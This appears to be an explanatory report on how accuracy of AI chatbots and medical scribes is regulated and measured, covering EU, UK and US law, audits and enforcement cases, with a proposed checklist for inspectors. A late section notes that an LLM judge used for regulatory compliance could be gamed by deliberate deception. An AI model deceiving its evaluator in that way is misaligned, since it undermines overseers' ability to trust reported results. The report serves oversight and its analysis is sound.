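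The IRS did have statistics on use, such as the number of chats and the average waiting time, but even these were unreliable. One report showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, when the system allows three. Officials had credited the chatbots with reducing phone calls, but TIGTA found that the IRS could not substantiate this. Even a confirmed fall in calls would not have shown that the answers were right, since people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to call.

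The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the province had noticed errors in AI scribes before approving them and had given those errors little weight. The province approved 20 scribes for doctors to buy. Each vendor had processed the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had checked the resulting notes. Nine of the 20 systems made up content, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

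Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points in the province's scoring, or 4%, and had no minimum, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still reached the 371 points needed for approval. The test was a sensible start, but it used two recordings per system, which could show that errors occurred but not how often. The 60% figure is the share of systems that recorded a wrong drug, not the share of their notes that contain one. A hospital that buys one of these systems still has to measure how often it records a wrong drug in its own patients' notes.

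## What existing rules require under the name of accuracy

An agency that checks a random sample of answers and publishes the error rate does more than most existing rules require. The European Union's AI Act requires accuracy but doesn't define it. Data protection law covers only statements about identifiable people, US medical-device law covers only software with a medical purpose, and the main US guidance on AI risk is voluntary. US consumer law applies to any company that advertises an accuracy figure, and was applied to two vendors in 2024 and 2025. Whether a provider could comply by using a coherence or completeness score depends on the rule.

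### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act's accuracy duties apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or it can be meant for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as filtering job applications, scoring credit or evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits.

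A general chatbot that drafts letters and answers trivia fits neither description. Its provider must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, but Article 15, the Act's main rule on accuracy, does not apply to it.

The benefits assistant is harder to classify. Suppose its agency is in an EU country. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss two chatbots for the officials who decide claims. One answers an official's legal questions about a particular application, and the Commission considers it high-risk because its answers influence the decision. The other supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, and is exempt if the official reviews the information, regardless of how often the chatbot is correct.

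The Commission's benefits examples do not include a chatbot that answers claimants' questions. The closest example is a system that matches people with support services and fills in their applications. The Commission does not consider this system high-risk because it does not evaluate eligibility. In the part on credit, the Commission also excludes from the high-risk category tools that tell loan applicants how their answers may affect their chances.

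An assistant that only explains general rules is therefore probably not high-risk. It might be if the agency intended it to ask a carer about her earnings and tell her whether she qualified. Under the draft, a system that a public authority uses only to evaluate eligibility is high-risk even if it plays no part in granting or refusing the benefit.

The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* says that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national regulators will probably follow the guidelines.

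### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as evaluating eligibility for benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under EU product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were in service before the duties began | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

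The 2030 deadline in the last row is easy to misread. In the regulation, it appears in a paragraph about systems already on the market or in service, so an agency that launched a new high-risk system in 2028 would presumably have to comply from the first day. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) gives the same deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, without limiting it to older systems.

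### What the AI Act requires

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not define accuracy, name a metric or set a minimum, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring accuracy. According to *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

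On its own, Article 15 might allow a provider to declare an accuracy of 4.6 out of 5 and explain in the small print that the score measures coherence. Other parts of the Act make this much harder to defend.

Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A chatbot that answers officials' legal questions is meant to state the law correctly, and a coherence score does not test that. Neither does a completeness score, unless the scorer compares answers with correct references. Because the metric and threshold must be set in advance, the provider cannot run six scorers and then choose the one with the best result. But the provider still chooses the threshold, and Article 9 does not rule out one of 80% correct answers, although the provider must also judge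 the remaining risk to be acceptable.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that state the accuracy users can expect, the metrics, and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. For the benefits assistant, these would include a delay in updating the guidance. The information must be "complete, correct and clear", and an accuracy figure that measured only coherence would arguably not be correct. According to the copy of Recital 74 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also avoid misleading statements about expected performance. The instructions are for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and Article 13 gives claimants no right to see them.

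Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the provider's technical file must include the metrics, the test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. It must give the expected accuracy overall and for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. The provider must also explain why its metrics are appropriate for the system. This requirement is probably the biggest obstacle to using a coherence score, because the provider would have to explain in writing why well-ordered reasoning shows that a legal answer is right.

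Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy. If a provider has declared that 95% of answers are correct, a steady coherence score cannot show that this is still true. However, Article 72 does not mention random samples, human checkers or confidence intervals.

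The July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start. A provider that waits for the guidance will have little time to collect a baseline.

Together, these provisions give a regulator good grounds to reject a coherence score as the only measure of accuracy for a system that answers factual questions. But this is an inference from several articles, since none of them states that accuracy means truth.

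A regulator would find a groundedness score harder to reject. A provider could argue that its system's purpose is to report the official guidance, so faithfulness to that guidance is the appropriate metric. This argument is reasonable as long as the guidance is current and the search finds the right page. A regulator could test it by asking what score an answer copied from last year's page would get.

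### What commentators add to the text

Summaries of the Act often contain more specific duties than the Act itself. *Article 15*, a summary by the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists actions that show compliance, including recording the system's "accuracy, error rates and limits" and alerting staff when performance drops. Article 15 of the Act mentions neither error rates nor alerts, so a provider could dispute that it needs them, though both are sensible and an error rate is a natural way to express accuracy.

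Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, find that the Act gives providers limited operational guidance, and offer a list of questions to help. They also point out that a company building a high-risk system on another company's language model is responsible for meeting the system's requirements but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. An agency that uses a commercial judge model may have the same problem. It can measure the judge's catch rate itself, but it can't find out how the judge was trained or always know when the model has changed.

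### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Providers may choose not to use a standard, but they must then describe their own solution in the technical file.

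Delays to the standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) still said the postponement would allow time to publish them. The EU therefore had an accuracy requirement but no harmonised method for measuring accuracy.

According to the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, the international specification ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 gives an overview of performance measures for classification, in which a system sorts items into categories. Its planned replacement will add regression (predicting numbers), clustering and recommendation. These tasks do not include writing answers in free text.

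A gate's scorer is a classifier because it sorts answers into those to flag and those to release, so the usual measures for classifiers, including the catch rate and false alarm rate, apply to it. But these measures don't determine which answers count as wrong. If a team labels every fluent, complete answer as right, its scorer can get excellent results on all the standard measures and still miss every answer that gives a false deadline.

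The European work programme has included two other relevant projects, a standard on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) and one on evaluating language-processing systems (ISO/IEC 23282). The second is the most relevant to generated text. It would have to distinguish between agreement with a reference answer, agreement with a source, and truth to be useful for the benefits assistant. It should not count word overlap with a reference answer as accuracy, because that mistake has misled researchers who test error detectors.

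### Accuracy in data protection law

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The rule covers only information about an identifiable person. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Britain's version of the law has the same principle.

The accuracy principle covers the benefits assistant's errors only when they involve personal data. It does not cover a false statement such as "The last day to claim is 31 March", which is not about any particular person. "Our records show that you earn £180 a week" is personal data, so a claimant who earns £140 can demand a correction.

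Neither a coherence score nor a completeness score is evidence that such a statement is true. The GDPR gives people a right to have incomplete data completed, but "incomplete" there refers to the data an organisation holds about a person. An answer could cover everything a claimant asked and still rest on a record that leaves out her second child.

Each person has a right to have errors about them corrected, so a low error rate does not remove the duty to correct. An organisation whose assistant describes 99% of claimants correctly must still correct what it holds about the others. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office distinguishes the legal principle of accuracy from "statistical accuracy", how often an AI system gets the right answer. Under its guidance, a system does not need perfect statistical accuracy to comply, but organisations should make clear when a record about someone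 is a statistical guess and not a fact.

In a preliminary report on ChatGPT in May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities said that users were likely to take the chatbot's statements about people as true, whether or not they were. The task force considered OpenAI's warnings about errors helpful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

Coherence has little to do with this principle, as a complaint from March 2025 shows. The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had described as a convicted murderer of his own children. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Those details made it more convincing, and a judge that checked only for coherence might well have given it the top score. The complaint sets out noyb's position and is not a ruling.

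### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. A 2016 law excludes many administrative tools and some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Companies generally sell AI scribes as documentation tools outside the FDA's device rules, so a hospital cannot assume that the FDA has checked how often a scribe invents a symptom.

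The exclusion for clinical advice does not cover software that advises patients directly, so a chatbot intended to diagnose a patient's chest pain would probably be a medical device. Its maker would need evidence that it was safe and effective for that purpose or, on the most common route to market, that it was as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. Coherence and completeness scores could not provide that evidence.

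The intended use also determines which errors matter. If a product only rewrote a doctor's finished note in plainer language, fluency would be part of its purpose, and a fluency score would be relevant evidence. The maker would still have to check that the new wording had not changed a dose or removed a "not".

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance recommending that makers of AI-enabled devices test performance in the intended population, report results for subgroups and plan for monitoring after sale. The draft is neither binding nor specific to generated text. In November 2024, an FDA advisory committee had discussed generative devices, including how hard it is to evaluate systems that can produce countless different outputs and sometimes make things up. After sale, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These reports reveal some harmful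 errors but, like complaints about the benefits assistant, cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

The clearest definition is in the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The framework uses an international definition of accuracy, "closeness of results of observations, computations, or estimates to the true values", or to values accepted as true. A coherence score does not meet this definition because it does not compare the output with a true value. A completeness score could meet it only in part, and only if the judge had a correct reference answer and counted a false statement as a missing fact.

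The framework also recommends that organisations report accuracy together with details of the test method and realistic test sets that represent expected use. For the benefits assistant, this would mean testing on questions that claimants ask. Organisations should also monitor a system's behaviour in production.

NIST's profile for generative AI, added in July 2024, lists "confabulation" as a risk, defined as any confidently stated error, whether or not the model repeats it. The profile suggests that teams check the sources and citations in a system's output before deployment and during monitoring. It also warns against drawing conclusions about performance from narrow or anecdotal tests, which would include a few impressive answers in a sales demonstration.

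NIST's definition of accuracy is not compulsory, so a provider that reports a coherence score as "accuracy" breaks no NIST rule. An agency buying from the provider can require in its contract an accuracy figure that meets the definition, along with the test set and the method.

### Texas and Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' records and drafted clinical notes. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000.

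The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces under the state's deceptive trade practices law and announced a settlement in September 2024. The investigation concluded that the company's error rate figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its rate accurately. The settlement did not include the state's own estimate of the error rate, so it does not establish how often the product was wrong.

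The claim would have been very hard to support. People would need to check about 300,000 randomly sampled summaries, and find no severe errors, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, the checks would take 25,000 hours. An automatic scorer could process that many summaries, but even if it wrongly flagged only one correct summary in 1,000, it would produce at least 100 false alarms for every real error at the advertised rate.

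The figure also means little without a definition of "severe". Doctors in the Davis study found errors with one of the two highest severity ratings in 5.3% of an AI scribe's draft notes. The study used a different product and a different scale, so it does not refute the claim by Pieces. But the company's rate is thousands of times lower, and it should explain what it counted.

The settlement imposed no fine. For five years, Pieces had to explain what any advertised metric meant and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It could not misrepresent its products' accuracy or its testing methods. It also had to tell customers about known risks and limitations, and give them the information they needed to watch for patterns of inaccuracy.

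Under these terms, Pieces could advertise a coherence score if it labeled the score as one and explained how it was calculated. Presenting the same score as a hallucination rate would be a misrepresentation. The terms bind only Pieces, but the Texas law behind them applies to other sellers.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Workado

Workado sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a text. The company advertised it as 98% accurate and said its developers had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, announced a complaint against Workado and a proposed order.

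According to the FTC, the tool's model had been trained to work well only on academic writing. In independent tests on general text, it was right 53% of the time. If half of the test texts were AI-generated, a coin toss would have done almost as well. The evidence therefore lacked a test on the kinds of text customers would submit.

The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. Workado may make claims about how well such products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, notify customers about the order and send compliance reports to the FTC.

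The same reasoning applies to an accuracy claim for the benefits assistant, although Workado's tool was a classifier and the assistant writes answers. A completeness score of 98% could support the claim that answers usually cover the whole question, but not the claim "98% accurate", which customers would take to mean that 98% of answers are right. Even if 98% of answers to questions about office opening hours were correct, that would not support the claim for a product that people use to ask about benefit entitlements.

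Consumer law regulates the claims a company makes but sets no minimum level of accuracy. Neither case created a general duty to measure an AI system's errors once it is in use. A vendor that advertises no accuracy figure and makes no misleading claims can sell an assistant without ever counting its wrong answers, unless a buyer insists on a count.

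## Deciding whether a provider's evidence counts as accuracy monitoring

None of these rules specifies how to measure a chatbot's errors, so they give little help to an inspector judging a provider's evidence. The inspector might work for a regulator, an auditor or a hospital considering buying an AI scribe. The evidence is usually a monitoring file in which the provider explains what it measured while the system was in use, how it measured it and what it found. The six questions below are one proposed way to read such a file, and they have no legal force.

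### Six questions for a monitoring file

1. Is the measured quality truth? The provider should count an answer as wrong if it makes a false claim or does not answer the question. The checkers should go by the facts or rules in force on the day, since agreement with the supplied documents is not enough.
2. What did the judge see? If a judge model produced any of the figures, the file should contain its full prompt and a list of the texts it received.
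3. What are the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate on this system's own errors? Results from a public benchmark or a planted-error test do not settle this.
4. Did people check a random sample? The inspector needs the method of selection, the number checked, the number wrong and a confidence interval.
5. Did the checkers grade errors by harm?
6. Does a bad result trigger action? The provider should have set the trigger in advance and named the person who must respond.

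A file counts as accuracy monitoring only if it includes a measure of truth and a random sample checked by people. The questions about the judge matter only if its verdicts enter the reported figure or the provider presents its gate as a safeguard. A provider can fix missing harm grades or a vague action plan fairly quickly, so an inspector could accept a file with those faults and set a deadline for fixing them.

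The test establishes whether the provider knows how often its assistant is wrong. An inspector who accepts the file must still decide whether that error rate is low enough to accept the system.

### Two files on the benefits assistant

Suppose two companies run versions of the benefits assistant for different agencies. Each sends the inspector a file headed "Accuracy monitoring" for July to September. (Both files are invented.)

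Company A had a judge model score all 900,000 of its answers, and the average coherence score was 96%. Company B had benefits experts check 1,500 released answers, and they found 66 wrong, an error rate of 4.4% (95% interval: 3.5% to 5.6%).

| Question | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the measured quality truth? | No, coherence | Yes, by the rules in force that day |
| What did the judge see? | The question and the answer | No judge contributed to the error rate |
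| Catch rate and false alarm rate? | Unknown; the judge repeated its own marks 99% of the time | Unknown for the company's gate |
| Random sample checked by people? | No | Yes, 1,500 released answers |
| Errors graded by harm? | No | Yes, 9 serious errors, or 0.6% (0.3–1.1%) |
| Does a bad result trigger action? | An alert if average coherence falls below 90% | A review if serious errors exceed 0.5%; staff corrected an outdated page and wrote to the claimants affected |

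The inspector should reject company A's file. An assistant with a coherence score of 96% could be wrong 2% or 30% of the time, and scoring every answer for coherence does not narrow that range. The 99% figure measures only the judge's consistency. Company A could get its first estimate of the assistant's error rate by having experts check 300 randomly chosen answers, which would take about 25 hours.

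Company B's file is acceptable, with two conditions. The sample contains no blocked answers, so the company cannot tell what share of errors its gate stops. It should not describe the gate as a safeguard until it has checked some blocked answers. The experts also work for the company, so an outsider should recheck some of the 1,434 answers they passed. If the experts missed 30% of the wrong answers, about 28 errors remain in that group. Rechecking 150 answers would take about 12 hours and give the outsider a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

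Company B may well have the worse assistant. If it releases 8,760 answers a day, its interval implies between about 28 and 100 serious errors a day, and the inspector might demand improvements. Company A has given the inspector no number to object to. If inspectors accepted both files, they would reward Company A for never checking whether its answers were correct.

### Judge scores as evidence of compliance

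Some researchers want runtime scores to serve as evidence of compliance. Dussert argues that a single audit before deployment soon goes out of date because the way people use a system keeps changing, which is a good reason to measure continuously. The open-source govllm system does this and quarantines a model when its judge scores fall too low.

The scores do not measure correctness, however. Dussert tested the judges on transparency, data privacy, manipulation, human oversight and resistance to injected instructions. Transparency is the closest of these to correctness, but its checklist covers only whether an answer admits its limits, separates facts from estimates and tells the user to verify sensitive information. An answer could pass by saying "The last day to claim is usually 31 March, but dates can vary, so please check with the agency" when the deadline is 31 January.

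The validation is also weak. Dussert alone wrote the expected answers for the 49 test cases, and the best of the four small judges agreed with them only 69.1% of the time. Each criterion has about ten cases, so its margin of error is 15 to 30 percentage points. Assigning each criterion to its best judge raised agreement to 72.6%, but Dussert chose the judges and measured the result on the same cases, so that figure is probably too high.

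Even these rates do not apply to the scores that can quarantine a model. In the validation, the judges reasoned step by step before answering yes-or-no questions. In live use, they receive a different prompt and score each criterion from 0 to 1 without reasoning first. Dussert did not validate the live prompt, so an inspector would have no catch rate for it.

Dussert distinguishes reliability from validity. One judge, Mistral 7B, had the lowest agreement with the expected answers, but its reasons matched its verdicts 92.7% of the time, so an inspector who read only its explanations would have found them convincing.

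Dussert also treats disagreement between judges as a reason to ask a person, whereas many systems would take a vote. Inspectors should welcome this, but judges often share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. In live use, each govllm judge also scores only its assigned criterion, so there is no second score to compare. Dussert fairly describes the system's output as "a statistical estimate, not a legal determination".

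*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on AI in finance, gives judge models a more limited role. It recommends using a fixed version of the judge, calibrating its scores against answers that people have rated, and having experts check it periodically. A provider that took these steps could answer the questions about the judge.

A well-designed dashboard may make it easier to forget what a score leaves out. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that the bank BNP Paribas uses when it reviews language models. Its main score, the Trust Factor, combines cyber resilience (35%), toxicity (25%), privacy (20%) and robustness (20%). The designers left out capability because a more capable model is not necessarily safer, so a model that often gets facts wrong could have an excellent Trust Factor. Quériaux and colleagues call the scores technical proxies, and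 reviewers can open any score to see the tests and the model's responses. Inspectors should ask for the same access to a provider's figures.

### Declared thresholds and missing measurements

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, require a provider to state and justify the numbers behind its compliance claims. A program then checks the system against them before each release. For robustness, which they measure with simulated attacks, the rule is

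threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop).

The same rule would work for accuracy. If company B claimed that 95% of its answers were right, tolerated a drop of 2 points and accepted a floor of 90%, its threshold would be 93%. Its estimated accuracy from the sample is 95.6%, and even the lower end of the interval, 94.4%, is above the threshold. The company has to give reasons for each number, so the inspector can dispute any of them.

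A provider can lower its threshold by claiming less. If company B claimed 91%, it would only have to meet the floor of 90%. The floor therefore matters most, but no harmonised EU standard sets one for benefits advice. The rule also would not stop a provider from choosing the wrong metric. If company A declared coherence as its accuracy measure, the program would compare 96% with 93% and record a pass. Paul and Nandy warn that passing their checks "certifies only the criteria encoded".

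Paul and Nandy's main example shows why an inspector should ask what triggers a new measurement. A financial advice chatbot drew on 84,000 documents, and its operator rebuilt the search index every week. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the rate of made-up content from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions, although the model had not changed. A rise that large is unlikely to be chance, but Paul and Nandy don't report who marked the answers. Their program detected the first rebuild because the documents no longer matched a stored fingerprint, and it then required a new assessment.

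For the benefits assistant, a check like this would start a retest whenever staff edited the guidance. But it would have missed the wrong earnings limit for carer's support, because that error arose without anyone editing the page.

The chatbot's operator reviewed only 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, and the program flagged this share, 0.4%, as far too small. Fifty random answers a day would be plenty for estimating an error rate, since 1,500 a month is enough to measure an error rate of 5% to within about 1.1 percentage points. The complaint is reasonable if the aim is human oversight of individual answers.

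Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, sort the faults in providers' evidence into types. Four concern accuracy:

- the provider has no accuracy metric, or one that does not suit the type of system;
- it has no absolute threshold, only a claim such as "better than baseline";
- it has tested the system only under laboratory conditions (they do not apply this type to generative systems);
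- it does not monitor accuracy in production.

Company A's coherence score should count as an unsuitable metric. But the program that looks for these faults mainly searches providers' questionnaire answers for key phrases. If company A wrote, "We monitor accuracy on all live traffic and alert staff below 90%", it would appear to have a metric, a threshold and live monitoring.

In a test on 41 questionnaire items from nine systems, the program found about 86% of the faults that two experts had identified, and was wrong about a fifth of the faults it reported. Driouich and colleagues present the program as support for expert review. An inspector could use their list to decide what to request, but would still need to see the measurements.

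### The cost of checking by hand

Providers with too many answers to read can check a random sample instead. Checking 500 of the benefits assistant's 300,000 monthly answers takes about 42 hours, roughly a quarter of one full-time job.

Auditors already assess human advice by reviewing a sample of it. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 of the nearly 3.8 million calls that the IRS had recorded on certain lines over three months. They found problems in 52, including dropped calls, long holds and 14 cases of inaccurate information. The resulting estimates were rough. On one group of lines, an estimated 18% of callers received poor service, with an interval from about 8% to 37%. The estimates were still precise enough to act on, and the IRS agreed to all three recommendations.

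Checking answers is a greater burden for small providers, because they need samples as large as those of big providers. A charity whose assistant gives 40 answers a day would have to check over 40% of them to reach 500 a month. It could instead check 100 a month and publish an accuracy figure every six months. Where errors do little harm, an inspector could also accept a wider confidence interval.

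### Questions without one right answer

An open question such as "What help can I get with heating costs?" has many good answers, but an answer that includes a closed scheme or a wrong amount is still wrong. Checkers can mark answers to open questions against a checklist of required facts.

Some answers will remain hard to mark. When the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked GOV.UK Chat about repaying a heating payment, the chatbot began with a confident "No" and only later suggested checking the income threshold. One checker might pass the answer because it mentions the threshold, and another might fail it because many people stop reading after the first line.

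*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) has a sensible method for such cases in medicine. Researchers add expert reviewers until the measured agreement barely changes, and they report how well the experts agree with one another before comparing a judge model with them. If experts still disagree, the researchers report a range of uncertainty rather than force a consensus. For example, if company B's experts could not settle 15 further answers among the 1,500, the company could report an error rate between 4.4% and 5.4%, depending on whether those answers count as errors, before allowing for sampling error.

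### Private conversations

Claimants tell the benefits assistant about their health, earnings and families, so a provider has good reason not to hand over its logs. It can remove names and other identifying details, then let the inspector read the answers on its premises. The inspector should choose which answers to check, for example by picking log entries at random, so that the provider cannot leave out the bad ones.

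Inspectors can also test a service without seeing any logs. During the 2025 tax filing season, TIGTA staff made 91 unannounced visits to IRS walk-in centres and asked one of three questions whose answers they knew. They received help on 61 visits and incorrect guidance on 28 of those, or 46% (Bramwell, 2026, *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*). On 19 other visits, staff gave brief replies that were incomplete or inaccurate. Counting those visits would raise the error rate to 59%, which is another reason to define an error before the test begins.

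Twenty of the 28 wrong answers concerned a single question, about a refund that had gone towards a spouse's unpaid taxes, so the 46% is not the error rate for tax questions in general. An inspector who puts test questions to a chatbot faces the same limit. The test can prove that serious errors occur and that a provider's reported figures are too favourable, but estimating how often users receive wrong answers still requires a random sample of real answers.

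### Providers that manipulate the figure

Once a regulator requires an error rate, providers have a reason to make it look low. This has happened with the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food benefits in the United States. The government used to pay bonuses to states with low error rates and penalise those with high ones. States check a random sample of about 50,000 cases a year. Federal staff then recheck about 25,000 of them (US Department of Agriculture, 2023).

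USDA OIG's *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015) reports that in all eight states auditors visited, private consultants or review committees had found ways to explain errors away instead of reporting them. The national error rate had meanwhile fallen to a record low of 3.2%. FNS, the federal agency that runs SNAP, disputed some of the findings and said the auditors had ignored other possible reasons for the drop.

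Later events supported the auditors. Virginia's social services department agreed to pay $7.1 million to settle claims over its figures. According to USDA OIG (2021), the department's methods were designed to report errors as correct or remove them from the sample. The Department of Justice recovered over $36 million in all from several states and a consulting firm. The Department of Agriculture suspended error-rate reporting for two years while it reviewed every state's system (USDA, 2018).

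These cases suggest that the inspector should draw the sample after the reporting period ends and have an outsider recheck answers that the provider marked as right. The provider should account for every answer it dropped from the sample. It should also keep its definition of an error fixed, or recalculate earlier figures when the definition changes. In 2012, the US government raised the smallest payment error that counted towards the SNAP error rate from $25 to $50. Raising the threshold lowers the reported rate without making any payment more accurate. A regulator should also punish false reporting more severely than a high error rate, because otherwise providers take a risk by measuring honestly.

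Providers can also manipulate a judge's score, so switching to one would not solve this. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) found that its judge could be gamed on at least one regulatory principle. It recommends that deployers of such judges report how often deliberate deception succeeds on each principle. An honestly measured error rate is harder to manipulate, because to lower it the provider has to answer more accurately or decline more questions. The file should therefore also give the share of questions left unanswered.

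### What to file fluency and completeness scores as

Fluency and completeness scores can still belong in a monitoring file, but under a separate heading from accuracy. The IRS auditors reported courtesy and accuracy separately. Callers received courteous service in more than 96% of the 200 calls, yet 14 callers received inaccurate information. Both results are useful to the IRS, but the courtesy rate does not measure accuracy.

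A provider can submit fluency scores as evidence of usability, ideally with tests in which claimants read the answers and explain what they would do next. It can submit completeness scores as evidence that answers deal with the whole question. A completeness score may also support the provider's accuracy testing before release if the judge compared the answers with current reference answers and was not instructed to ignore false statements.

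Both scores also help detect sudden malfunctions. If a software update cut answers off mid-sentence, the average completeness score might drop within an hour, long before the problem showed up in the monthly sample. The provider should also track the share of answers in which the assistant says it has no information, because some completeness rubrics give those answers full marks.

When either score drops, staff should check extra answers by hand and leave them out of the random sample used to calculate the published error rate. They should still do the monthly checks when the scores are steady.
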